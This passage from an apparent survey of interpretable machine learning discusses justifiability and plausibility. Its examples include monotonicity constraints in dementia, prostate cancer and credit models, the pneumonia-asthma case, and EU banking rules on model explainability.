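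A count also ignores how many people each violation affects. Suppose a lender compares two models on 10,000 applicants. Model A breaks one constraint for 30% of them, perhaps by lowering the predicted risk when a person in a certain income band misses another payment. Model B breaks two constraints, each for 1% of applicants. Let $s_k(m)$ be the share of applicants for whom model $m$ breaks constraint $k$, and let $w_k$ be the weight that the lender gives to that constraint. A weighted score for violations is

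$$V(m) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(m).$$

With all weights set to 1,

$$V(A) = 0.30, \qquad V(B) = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.$$

A is more justifiable by the number of violations, with one against B's two, but B has a far better weighted score because it treats at most 200 people contrary to domain knowledge, while A does so to 3,000. If the two constraints B violates have equal weight, that weight would have to be more than 15 times the weight of the constraint A violates for A to score better.

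The weighted score is usually more sensible, partly because a count depends on how someone wrote the knowledge down. If the lender splits "late payments raise risk" into one constraint for short delays and another for long ones, a model that gets both wrong goes from one violation to two, even though the model hasn't changed. However, adding up shares of people suits soft constraints better than hard ones. If one of the constraints B violates is a legal requirement, the lender can't use B, even though it breaks the law for only 100 applicants.

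Martens and colleagues' 2011 metric is also based on cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues paraphrase it as essentially a weighted sum over variables, in which each variable contributes the fraction of cases where the model needs it to tell the classes apart. A variable that matters to few cases therefore has little influence on the score unless its weight is large. Martens and colleagues applied the metric to credit scoring and customer churn.

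*RULEM* (Verbeke, Martens and Baesens, 2017) describes a program that looks for violations of monotonicity in a finished rule set or decision tree and adds rules to remove them. The paper also derives two indices from this procedure that measure how far a model agrees with its constraints. On 14 public datasets, the original rule sets averaged 92.66% on one index and 91.28% on the other, with lowest scores of 34.44% and 40.1%.

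Ordinary rule learners thus came close to agreement most of the time, without being required to respect the constraints. But some of the results behind the averages were very poor, so a company can't assume that its own model is among the good ones. The scores also measure only monotonicity, so a rule set could reach 100% and still contradict something else that specialists know, such as which of two symptoms matters more.

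### Scoring a model against a written protocol

Clinical protocols are a ready source of explicit domain knowledge in medicine. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, compared two neural networks with a simple protocol for diabetes. Under its two rules, a person with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and a blood glucose level of at least 126 will develop diabetes, and a person with a BMI of at most 25 and a glucose level of at most 100 will not. The data came from 768 Pima women, members of a Native American population with a high rate of the disease.

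Their first measure is relative accuracy. Let $y$ be the true outcome for a patient, $r$ the protocol's prediction and $\hat{y}$ the model's. Then

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of patients with } r = y = \hat{y}}{\text{number of patients with } r = y}.$$

This is the share of the protocol's correct predictions that the model also gets right. It matters because a hospital might be reluctant to adopt a model that is better on average but makes mistakes the existing protocol would have avoided.

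The researchers trained one network on the data alone and another with 2.5 times the usual weight on patients for whom the protocol was right. The networks' ordinary accuracy was almost the same, at 76.2% and 76.5%, but their relative accuracy was 90.3% and 96.5%. The first network was therefore wrong in nearly 10% of the cases that the protocol handled correctly, and the second in 3.5%. Because the researchers had trained the second network towards this result, the comparison shows that the measure can detect a difference that ordinary accuracy misses, but not that patients would be better off.

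Relative accuracy leaves out every patient for whom the protocol is wrong or has no answer, such as anyone with a BMI of 27. This avoids rewarding a model for copying the protocol's mistakes. But the measure covers only predictions, so a model could agree with the protocol on every patient for reasons no doctor would accept.

Sirocchi and colleagues therefore added a second measure, explanation similarity. They extracted rules from each network and compared the rule that applied to a patient with the protocol's rule for the same patient. The thresholds in the rules divide each input into intervals, and each rule gets a 1 for every interval it allows and a 0 for every one it excludes. If the only thresholds are those in the protocol, BMI and glucose have three intervals each. The protocol's rule for diabetes allows only the top interval of each, which gives 001 001. An extracted rule that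 requires high glucose but has no condition on BMI gives 111 001. The two rules agree in four of the six places, so their similarity is 0.67.

The network that had learned from the protocol also scored higher on explanation similarity, whichever of four formulas the team used and however many rules they extracted. Unlike relative accuracy, which scores the network itself, explanation similarity scores the extracted rules. These rules only approximate the networks, reproducing their predictions with an accuracy above 85%.

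### Other things that "justifiable" and "justification" mean

In logical analysis of data, a branch of rule learning with roots in discrete mathematics, justifiability depends on what kind of information a rule-based classifier takes from the training data to classify new cases, not on domain knowledge. In *Logical Analysis of Data*, Boros, Crama and colleagues (2011) use the word this way and show that decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which classify a case by its resemblance to known ones, are automatically justifiable. Verbeke, Martens and Baesens use it to mean agreement with domain knowledge. No tree has that automatically, so they wrote a program to find violations in trees.

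Other researchers write about justifying a single prediction, which means giving someone reasons to accept it. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017), Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown generate short texts for users who know their field but not machine learning. The texts discuss the evidence for a prediction and leave out how the model works. To choose what to mention, the program compares each input's effect with its importance. The effect is the input's weight in the model multiplied by its value in this case, and the importance is the same weight multiplied by the input's average value in the predicted class.

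Suppose missed payments have a weight of 0.5 and refused applicants have missed four on average, so the feature's importance is 2. If the model refuses somebody who has missed none, the feature's effect is 0. Biran and McKeown call this missing evidence, and the justification mentions it because the user may take it as a reason to doubt the refusal. In their experiment, such justifications significantly helped people decide whether predictions were correct. A justification can expose a prediction that conflicts with what the user knows, and it still depends on the model because the model's weights determine which evidence appears.

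*Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) presents a method that justifies predictions without access to the model, by imitating legal argument from precedent. In one example, a classifier predicts that an attack with ten casualties and a sophisticated weapon was terrorism. The program cites an earlier terrorist attack with five casualties and a simple weapon. An imaginary opponent objects that sophisticated weapons are more typical of other crimes. The program counters this with domain knowledge that a high number of casualties outweighs the sophistication of the weapon, and may add a condition, such as at least four casualties.

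The method assumes something close to monotonicity. Higher values of each input favour one particular outcome, and a precedent settles a new case if every difference between them favours the precedent's outcome. Peters and colleagues obtain some of their domain knowledge by running a rule learner on the data and letting experts debate or change the resulting rules. If the classifier learned from the same data, its agreement with these rules is weaker evidence than agreement with what experts believed beforehand.

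The argument method that Peters and colleagues build on also guarantees that the side defending the prediction can win, because the program may answer an objection even when it has nothing to offer in compensation. Every prediction, including a wrong one, therefore has a justification. A high score for justifiability in the Belgian sense is informative because a model can fail to get one, but the existence of a justification under this argument method does not show whether the model agrees with domain knowledge.

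## Should a model have to agree with what experts believe?

When a learned model contradicts the experts who are meant to use it, its builders can treat the conflict as a fault to fix or a finding to investigate. Good evidence supports requiring agreement when several models predict equally well and the experts' belief is sound. The evidence does not support rejecting every model that contradicts an expert, because experts are sometimes wrong, and sometimes the model's prediction and the expert's belief are about different things.

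### The patient who does not know the date

An influential early test of the requirement concerned dementia. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, used records of people who had taken two standard screening tests, which ask, for example, for the date and for a name and address heard a few minutes earlier. Doctors add up the scores and compare the total with a threshold. Programs that learned from the answers to individual questions were more accurate than this threshold. In the group's earlier work, such programs had also outperformed the average practitioner at screening for early dementia. But Pazzani and colleagues doubted that doctors would adopt what the programs had learned.

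The first rule in one list, learned from data on 300 patients, classifies patients as normal if they have more than 5 years of education, do not know the date, and do not know the name of a nearby street. Any neurologist would take the last two conditions as signs of impairment. The second rule classifies patients as normal if they are over 86 and needed more than two attempts to repeat an address.

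The program, FOCL, produces such rules because it builds each one a condition at a time. It picks the condition that best separates normal from impaired patients, then chooses the next by looking only at patients who meet the first. After two or three steps, few patients are left. If ten remain and the three who got the date wrong all happen to be healthy, not knowing the date looks like a perfect sign of health. A misdiagnosis or a lucky guess in the records can have the same effect.

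Pazzani and colleagues changed FOCL so that a user could declare in advance which answers may count as signs of impairment and which as signs of health. The program then ignored any condition that contradicted these declarations. Over 50 random splits of the data, with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing, the original program was right 90.6% of the time and the constrained one 90.7%. Avoiding conditions that conflicted with medical knowledge therefore did not reduce accuracy, even though they made up nearly half of the conditions in the unconstrained lists (2.13 of 4.65 on average).

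The team then showed two neurologists 32 lists in random order, 16 of which were learned with the constraints. The neurologists rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients.

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of violations | 0.43 | 0.62 |
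| Strength of correlation between rating and number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of rules | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The first neurologist had been involved in the project for about a year and knew its purpose, which may have affected the ratings. The second was independent and did not know the purpose, yet the constraints raised that neurologist's ratings by almost as much. Willingness was more closely related to violations than to length. But FOCL had trimmed every list, so the experiment cannot show how neurologists would react to long ones.

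The earlier comparison had only two raters. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), by the same three researchers, repeated it on two medical problems, dementia and the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

Pazzani and colleagues describe their subject as comprehensibility, but they measured willingness to follow a rule. A neurologist can easily apply "does not know the date", so the rule is comprehensible by Muggleton and colleagues' definition, though it lacks justifiability.

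Even with the constraints, the independent neurologist was very reluctant, giving an average rating of 2.38 out of 10. The last rule in one of the constrained lists may explain why. It classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal. This satisfies the constraint that impairment becomes less likely with more education, but a retired professor could fail every question on both tests and still be classified as normal. Getting the direction of each relation right is only a small part of agreeing with what a neurologist knows.

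### Choosing between models that predict equally well

The constraints did not reduce accuracy in the dementia study because many rule lists fitted the data about equally well. Pazzani and colleagues mention an earlier search that found over 25,000 decision trees consistent with one set of 20 training examples. Even among trees with five or fewer tests, an average of 20 fitted the examples.

Write $\text{err}(m)$ for the share of cases that model $m$ gets wrong, $\text{err}^*$ for the lowest share that any available model achieves, and $\varepsilon$ for the smallest difference that the data can reliably detect. The models that are as good as the best one, as far as anyone can tell, are

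$$C = \{\, m : \text{err}(m) \le \text{err}^* + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Accuracy gives no basis for choosing between the members of $C$, but a learning program still picks one, often because of an accident such as which condition it examined first. Choosing the member that violates the fewest constraints loses no measurable accuracy, and it should do better than an accidental choice if the experts' beliefs are right more often than not. This is the best argument for the requirement, and it is more modest than claiming that experts should overrule data.

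As data accumulate, $C$ might shrink until only models that agree with sound knowledge are left. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. The models predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. The team first asked five clinicians how an increase in each input would affect survival if the others stayed fixed. Where most of them agreed on a direction, the team discussed the input with its main clinical collaborator. The team ultimately constrained nine of the 23 inputs so that a higher value could never raise predicted survival: age, the score for other illnesses, the blood marker PSA, and six measures of the cancer's stage or grade.

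The researchers compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Trained on 68,345 patients, the constrained and unconstrained models both scored 0.77. But more data had not removed the unconstrained model's conflict with clinical knowledge. Its predictions still moved up and down as tumour stage or PSA rose, even at values where the data contained many patients.

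The team also trained 300 pairs of models at each of 18 smaller sample sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constraints improved accuracy with 100 or 200 patients, when the data alone were a poor guide, but made no difference to accuracy with more. The gap between the two models' predictions narrowed at first as the data increased, then levelled off. Clinicians could therefore have had a model consistent with their knowledge at every size tested, without losing accuracy.

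Vallon and colleagues tested whether their models were so flexible that any constraint, even a foolish one, would leave performance unchanged. They reversed all nine constraints, so that a more advanced cancer could never lower predicted survival, and the reversed models did significantly worse at every size. Pazzani and colleagues had tried the same thing, and accuracy fell from 90.7% to 88.1%. In both cases the data supported the experts' beliefs taken together, but not necessarily each belief, since one mistaken constraint among nine might not change the accuracy noticeably.

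### Whether clinicians can tell the difference

If the requirement is meant to win experts' acceptance, experts should prefer the constrained model when they see it. Vallon and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with six clinicians. For each of 36 patients, a clinician saw two bar charts, one from each model, and chose the one that showed the better prediction. Each chart used SHAP, a widely used method, to estimate which five inputs had most influenced the prediction and how far each had raised or lowered it. The clinicians had watched a ten-minute video on reading the charts and answered test questions about them. They did not know how the models differed.

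They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 41.2% to 54.2%, so they showed no overall preference for it. They were also no more confident when they chose it, averaging 2.62 out of 5, compared with 2.65 when they chose the other model.

Vallon and colleagues emphasise that clinicians picked the constrained model more often when the two charts for a patient were further apart. Each extra unit of distance raised the odds by about a third ($p = 0.031$). They take this as first evidence that clinicians can recognise the better-aligned model when the difference is large enough. That may be so, but it is weak evidence that clinicians prefer models that respect their knowledge. Clinicians picked the constrained model less than half the time overall, so a preference for it at large distances implies roughly the opposite preference at small ones. Also, only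 one clinician judged each patient, and all the models were trained on just 400 patients.

The neurologists in Pazzani and colleagues' study could see the offending conditions in the rules they read, whereas the prostate specialists saw a chart for one patient at a time. Monotonicity concerns how predictions compare between patients who differ in one input, so a chart for a single patient cannot show a violation directly. An expert may therefore be comfortable with many individual predictions from a model whose overall behaviour contradicts what the expert believes.

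### What the constraints cost

In medicine the constraints looked free, but that is not true everywhere. Ben-David and colleagues warned in 2009 that adding monotonicity to a learning algorithm can impair its accuracy. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the loss for models that predict whether a borrower will default. The study used five public datasets and three software libraries, and compared constrained and unconstrained models that had learned from the same cases. It defines the price of monotonicity as

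$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{constrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}}} \times 100\%.$$

If the AUC falls from 0.800 to 0.784, the relative loss is 2%. This slightly understates the practical loss, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The model's advantage over guessing falls from 0.300 to 0.284, a loss of more than 5%.

Koklev also trained models with every constraint reversed, using one of the libraries, XGBoost. The prices in the table are for that library.

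| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Price, expected direction | Price, reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% (could be zero) | 2.5% (could be zero) |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

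Across all three libraries, requiring agreement reduced predictive performance by between about zero and 2.9%, and by no more than 0.2% on the two largest datasets. A lender with hundreds of thousands of past loans and a few well-founded beliefs about them can therefore require a model to agree with those beliefs and lose almost no performance. If a belief had the direction of an effect wrong, requiring agreement would reduce performance substantially.

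The Polish companies are the exception, and AUC shows only part of the damage. Fewer than 5% of them went bankrupt. On a version of AUC that focuses on finding such rare cases, the constraints lowered scores by between 13.6% and 16.4%. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, got worse by about 13%. A bank that only ranks companies by risk might accept the constrained model, but one that uses the probabilities to set prices or capital reserves would have good reason to object.

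Koklev suggests that the Polish models had too many constraints for the amount of data. Alternatively, some of the 41 beliefs may have been false for these companies, or true only within a certain range. Reversing all of them made the loss only 1.6 times as large, compared with about 100 times on Give Me Some Credit. If most of the Polish constraints had been both correct and important, reversing them should have done more harm. One dataset can't settle this, especially since a model can often compensate for a bad constraint on one financial ratio by relying on a similar ratio.

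The performance losses are probably also smaller than they would be if the constraints came from experts' unaided beliefs. Koklev chose the constraints by economic reasoning and earlier research, but checked them against the training data and left out any input for which the evidence was mixed. The clinicians' beliefs in Vallon and colleagues' survey were not checked in this way, although a majority of the clinicians had to agree.

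### Patterns worth finding because nobody expected them

Researchers who search databases for new knowledge have the opposite problem to Pazzani and colleagues, because their programs find many accurate patterns that only repeat what everyone knows. In *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995) argued that a pattern can be interesting either because the user can act on it or because it is unexpected, meaning that it contradicts what the user believes. They returned to the problem in *What Makes Patterns Interesting in Knowledge Discovery Systems* (1996).

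They measure unexpectedness by how far a pattern changes the user's beliefs. Let $B$ be the user's set of beliefs, $\alpha$ one of them, $\xi$ the evidence so far and $p$ the new pattern. Then

$$I(p, B) = \sum_{\alpha \in B} \frac{\left| P(\alpha \mid p, \xi) - P(\alpha \mid \xi) \right|}{P(\alpha \mid \xi)}.$$

In their example, a university department is 85% sure that students rate instructors more highly than courses. A new report agrees. Suppose such a report has a probability of 0.62 if the belief is true and 0.42 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the department's confidence rises to

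$$\frac{0.62 \times 0.85}{0.62 \times 0.85 + 0.42 \times 0.15} \approx 0.893.$$

The relative change in confidence is about 0.05. If the report instead contradicts the belief, and the two probabilities are swapped, confidence falls to about 0.793, a relative change of 0.07. The contradiction is therefore more interesting than the confirmation. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin prove that this is always so when the user thinks the belief is more likely true than false and the probabilities are symmetric in this way.

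A justifiability score penalises a rule that violates a constraint because doctors are meant to follow the rule, whereas the formula rewards it as a discovery for them to investigate. Bui-Thi, Meysman and Laukens note in *Clustering association rules to build beliefs and discover unexpected patterns* that unexpected patterns can reveal a failing in prior knowledge. For example, doctors once wrongly believed that beta-blockers harm patients with heart failure. A program under a hard constraint based on that belief could not have learned the truth, however many records it examined.

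Surprise alone is a poor guide to truth, though. The link between not knowing the date and mental health was very unexpected, but it was almost certainly a coincidence in a small group of patients. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin partly allow for this by separating hard beliefs, which a user will never revise, from soft ones, which a user will revise given new evidence. If a report shows more students answering a survey than were registered for the course, it contradicts a hard belief and must be wrong, but it is still interesting because it exposes a mistake in the data. When a pattern contradicts a soft belief, Silberschatz and Tuzhilin advise checking the data.

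The two positions are closer than they first appear. Pazzani and colleagues write that users could tolerate violations if accuracy required them, and that such violations might lead to new insights. They planned a less strict version of FOCL that would accept a condition whose effect ran opposite to what experts expected when no other condition was informative enough. That seems better than an absolute ban, because it would remove the date rule, for which the program had equally good substitutes, but keep a surprising relation that the data strongly supported.

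It is still unclear whose beliefs the program should use. The two neurologists agreed that the constrained lists were better, but one rated them more than twice as highly as the other did. In the prostate study, only three of the five clinicians had to agree for an input to be put forward for a constraint. For some inputs, experts may be unable to name one direction. Koklev gives the example of age in credit scoring, where risk often falls and then rises again.

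### The pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best-known case in this dispute. In the mid-1990s, a large American project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A rule learner found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than others. The rule looked absurd because doctors know that asthma seriously complicates pneumonia.

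The rule nevertheless matched the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, and this treatment made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Following the rule would have meant sending such patients home without that care.

The model had estimated one probability and the hospital needed another:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}).$$

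About 11% of all patients in the dataset died. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die under usual care but 20% would die at home. Then the rule is correct that their risk is below the 11% average, but a hospital that sent them home because of it would quadruple their risk. The doctors' belief that asthma is dangerous concerns the risk at home, so it doesn't contradict the rule if the rule is read strictly, as a prediction about patients under usual care.

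Supporters of the requirement can fairly cite this case as strong evidence. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the danger, because asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. A constraint that asthma may never lower the predicted risk would have blocked the rule. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a weight. The team decided not to use the networks on patients. It assumed that they had also learned the asthma pattern, which it knew how to correct, but it worried that they might contain similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

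But this worry also shows that a list of constraints protects only against conflicts that somebody foresaw. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets, and it too contained the asthma effect. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care was again the cause. They noticed these effects by reading the model, which consists mainly of one graph per input and adds up the risk from each.

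Opponents can add that the surprising rule was valuable. It was evidence that intensive care was saving asthma patients, and it revealed a general problem with using these records to decide whom to admit. A program that silently discarded the rule would have hidden that problem and left the chest pain effect in place. Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. In slides for the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under normal care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

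Domain knowledge can show that a prediction is unsafe without supplying the right number, so the repair is largely guesswork. Caruana and colleagues can delete the asthma graph, which leaves the model's average prediction unchanged because each graph averages zero over the training patients. But the model would then treat asthma as irrelevant, when the doctors believe it makes patients much more vulnerable. They can instead redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, but the data are little help in deciding by how much, since asthma patients usually went straight to intensive care.

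Using expert knowledge also made the model perform slightly worse in this project. Medical experts had divided each continuous input into ranges, such as ages 40 to 54 and 55 to 63, for methods that could not handle continuous inputs. When Caruana and colleagues trained their readable model on these ranges instead of the original values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. By comparison, the model's advantage over logistic regression was 0.014. The ranges made clinical sense, but they discarded detail that the model could use.

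The case best supports a middle position, which is to look for conflicts between a model and domain knowledge before the model is used, and to find the reason for each. Some conflicts will be coincidences and some will be discoveries. Others, as with asthma, will reflect true patterns that are dangerous to rely on for the model's purpose.

### What banking law requires

For European banks, the question is partly a legal one. Many of them use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and the estimates affect how much capital the bank must hold. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), known as the Capital Requirements Regulation, sets rules for these models. Its Article 174, in the UK's published copy, *Use of models* (2019), requires a model that sorts borrowers into risk grades to have good predictive power and no material biases.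 The model's input variables must also form "a reasonable and effective basis for the resulting predictions".

"Effective" presumably refers to prediction, so "reasonable" must require something more. An input that improves accuracy for no reason anyone can give would be hard to defend under this wording. But the article does not mention expert opinion. It concerns the choice of inputs, so it does not directly forbid a model in which a sensible input has an unexpected effect.

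*Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (Better Regulation, 2017) reproduces European Banking Authority guidelines that come closer to requiring justifiability. Banks that complement a statistical model with human judgement must assess whether the model's risk drivers contribute to the result "in line with their economic meaning". If higher debt lowered the predicted risk, for example, the bank would have to assess whether that made economic sense. The bank must also analyse how human judgement affects the model's performance, justify that judgement, and document its rationale and the experts involved. To analyse the effect on performance, a bank could compare models with and without constraints, as Koklev does.

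The European Central Bank (ECB) decides whether the banks it supervises may use such models. Its revised guide to internal models, published in July (ECB, 2025), has a new section that clarifies what the ECB expects of machine learning. According to *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), by the law firm A&O Shearman, the section is meant to ensure that these models are adequately explainable. The consultancy Management Solutions (2025) lists the section's main concerns as explainability, justified complexity and robust governance. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models* reports that the section remains in a later version of the guide.

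The ECB presents the guide as an account of how it understands the existing rules and intends to apply them. The guide is not a source of law, and the ECB added in an August 2025 newsletter that it does not alter or exceed those rules. Requiring a model to be explainable is also different from requiring it to agree with experts. A bank could explain that its model lowers the predicted risk for people with more debt, and the supervisor could then ask why. Monotonicity constraints are a convenient way for a bank to avoid that question, but these provisions do not require them.

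## Plausibility: whether a user accepts a model

A model can satisfy the constraints that experts set and still fail to convince them. The independent neurologist in Pazzani and colleagues' study, for example, was reluctant to follow even the constrained rule lists. Fürnkranz and colleagues use the word plausibility for the further quality that makes a user accept a model. Like comprehensibility and justifiability, they define it by comparing two models. Write $a(m)$ for the probability that a user accepts model $m$. Then

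$$m_1 \text{ is more plausible than } m_2 \iff a(m_1) > a(m_2).$$

They use a Cambridge Dictionary definition of "accepted": "generally agreed to be satisfactory or right". A researcher can test comprehensibility by counting people's mistakes, but plausibility depends on how users perceive a model, so the researcher has to ask them.

In their experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people which of two rules was more plausible. This differs slightly from the definition, which is whether a user accepts a model, because a person can prefer one model to another and accept neither. The independent neurologist came close to doing so, rating the constrained lists higher than the others but still poorly.

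The instructions to participants also explained plausibility with other dictionary senses: "seeming reasonable or probable", "seeming likely to be true, or able to be believed", and "possibly true; able to be believed". These senses set different standards, since almost any rule is possibly true but far fewer are probable.

Plausibility also has a technical meaning in Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of uncertain evidence. There, the plausibility of a claim is one minus the degree of belief that the claim is false, regardless of whether any user finds it convincing.

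### Does acceptance require understanding and agreement?

Fürnkranz and colleagues put their three notions in order. Users have to comprehend a model before they can check it against what they know, and a model that conflicts with domain knowledge is not plausible. Models that users comprehend and that agree with domain knowledge can still differ in plausibility.

Their evidence comes from Explain-a-LOD, a program that looks for rules to explain a published statistic. For example, it takes a ranking of cities by quality of living and adds facts about each city from Linked Open Data, a network of public databases that programs can combine. Users rated some of the resulting rules highly and others poorly.

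| Rules that users rated highly | Rules that users rated poorly |
|---|---|
| IF many events take place THEN quality is high | IF at least 1 record made AND at least 22 companies or organisations THEN quality is high |
| IF host city of the Summer Olympics THEN quality is high | IF at least 18 bands AND more than 1 airline founded in 2000 THEN quality is high |
| IF African capital THEN quality is low | IF no records made AND average January temperature at most 16 THEN quality is low |

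Anyone with the relevant facts could apply all six rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues also consider all six consistent with prior knowledge. For example, the number of records made in a city could reasonably go along with a high quality of life, even though nobody would list it among the main reasons for living there. If they are right, comprehensibility and justifiability together don't determine plausibility.

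The example does not show why the ratings differ. The popular rules all have one condition, while the unpopular ones have two and also contain odd thresholds. A reader could accept the rule about African capitals because they know something about the ranking or because they believe a stereotype, and the rating would be the same. The example also can't test whether justifiability is necessary for plausibility, because none of the six rules clearly violates anything people know.

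Plausibility is subjective, but people's ratings of it need not be arbitrary. *User Study*, a page of results for Explain-a-LOD, lists average ratings for hypotheses about corruption. The lowest-rated was that countries with music groups that disbanded in 2008 have low corruption. The intra-class correlation, which measures agreement between raters and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.90. Individual raters may have agreed much less if that figure describes averages over all the raters, as such figures often do.

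Testing the proposed order requires rules that conflict with domain knowledge, such as IF heart failure AND beta-blocker THEN higher risk of death. This rule contradicts the results of large trials and the views of present-day cardiologists, but a patient who knows only that the drug weakens the heartbeat may well accept it. If justifiability means agreement with specialists, the rule is plausible to the patient but not justifiable, and the proposed order fails.

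The order still holds in this case if the relevant knowledge is the user's own, as in Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition of justifiability, because the rule contradicts nothing that the patient believes. But then a model can be justifiable and plausible only because its user is misinformed. Users can even accept a model that conflicts with their own beliefs. A cardiologist in the 1990s might have held what Silberschatz and Tuzhilin call a soft belief that beta-blockers were harmful in heart failure, then read the results of CIBIS-II and accepted a rule that contradicted it.

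Users don't have to comprehend a model to accept it. Patients can accept a risk score on a doctor's recommendation without being able to calculate it. People can also accept a rule because they have misread it. Someone who takes "European capital AND Olympic host" to cover every city that is either one will apply the rule to the wrong cities, so by Muggleton and colleagues' definition they comprehend it poorly, but they may still find it convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues found signs of this misreading of "and" in their experiments.

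The order therefore better describes what acceptance should be based on than when people accept things. The definitions also could not support a strict requirement, because they only rank models and set no minimum level of comprehensibility or justifiability.

### Believable or useful

When discussing justifiability, Fürnkranz and colleagues treat plausibility as an epistemic aspect of interpretability, similar to trustworthiness and credibility. But when defining plausibility, they call it a pragmatic aspect, which concerns how useful a user perceives a model to be. The dictionary sense of "accepted" that they use covers both, since a user can find a model "right" or merely "satisfactory".

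The forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is very plausible on the epistemic reading but implausible on the pragmatic one.

Whether plausibility is epistemic or pragmatic also determines if a user can be mistaken. If it is epistemic, a person who finds a false rule plausible has made an error that data can reveal. If it is pragmatic, the judgment depends largely on what the person wanted from the explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of explaining why a patient caught a disease. The doctor may want an explanation based on the patient's medical conditions, while the patient may want one based on habits. Both explanations can be true, so a doctor who finds the one about habits unsatisfactory has not made a factual error.

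Participants were asked what seemed true or probable, with no mention of a purpose, which fits the epistemic reading better. The ratings are therefore better evidence of what people believe than of what they would use. A hospital that wanted to know whether its doctors would adopt a model would have to ask them that separately, as Pazzani and colleagues did when they asked neurologists how willing they were to follow a list.

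### From acceptance to agreement with the data

Kliegr and colleagues propose plausibility as a measure of interpretability, partly because no measure is generally accepted and partly because plausibility meets Freitas's demand that a measure reflect what a model's conditions mean.

Measures other than plausibility also depend on what a model's conditions mean. People make more mistakes with conditions they don't understand, so the number of mistakes depends on meaning, as does the number of conflicts with domain knowledge. Kliegr and colleagues also weaken their case for plausibility by conceding that users may have misunderstood a rule they find plausible.

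They respond that interpretable machine learning should instead try to align perceived plausibility with objective plausibility, meaning the plausibility that the data support. They relate objective plausibility to a rule's confidence and to its support, which indicates how robust the confidence figure is.

The amended aim requires a different kind of measure. A designer who wants acceptance, which is a single quantity, will always want more of it, but alignment is a relation between two quantities, so more acceptance can make it worse.

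Kliegr and colleagues give no formula for alignment, but one is easy to construct. Confidence alone will not do for the objective side, because it ignores the size of the sample. The Laplace estimate, a standard formula in rule learning, corrects for this by pulling small samples towards one half. If a rule is right in $a$ cases and wrong in $b$, the estimate is

$$q(r) = \frac{a+1}{a+b+2}.$$

One success in one case gives 0.67, while 89 successes in 98 cases give 0.90. Let $p(r)$ be the average probability that users assign to the rule's prediction being right. The gap between perceived and objective plausibility is then

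$$D(r) = |\,p(r) - q(r)\,|.$$

Three invented rules about films each predict a good rating and match 98 films in a collection where half the films have good ratings.

| Condition | Films predicted correctly | Objective, $q$ | Perceived, $p$ | Gap, $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director has won an award | 54 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Title begins with a vowel | 49 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Released in February AND one-word title | 89 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

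The award rule has the highest acceptance and the vowel rule the lowest. But the vowel rule has the smallest gap, because users think it is no better than tossing a coin and are nearly right. The February rule has the largest gap, because users doubt it even though it is right nine times out of ten.

Now suppose the software prints the number of correct predictions beside each rule. Users lower their estimate for the award rule to 0.60, raise it for the February rule to 0.80, and leave it unchanged for the vowel rule. The average gap falls from 0.27 to 0.07, but average acceptance stays at 0.62, so a designer who measured only acceptance would think the change had achieved nothing.

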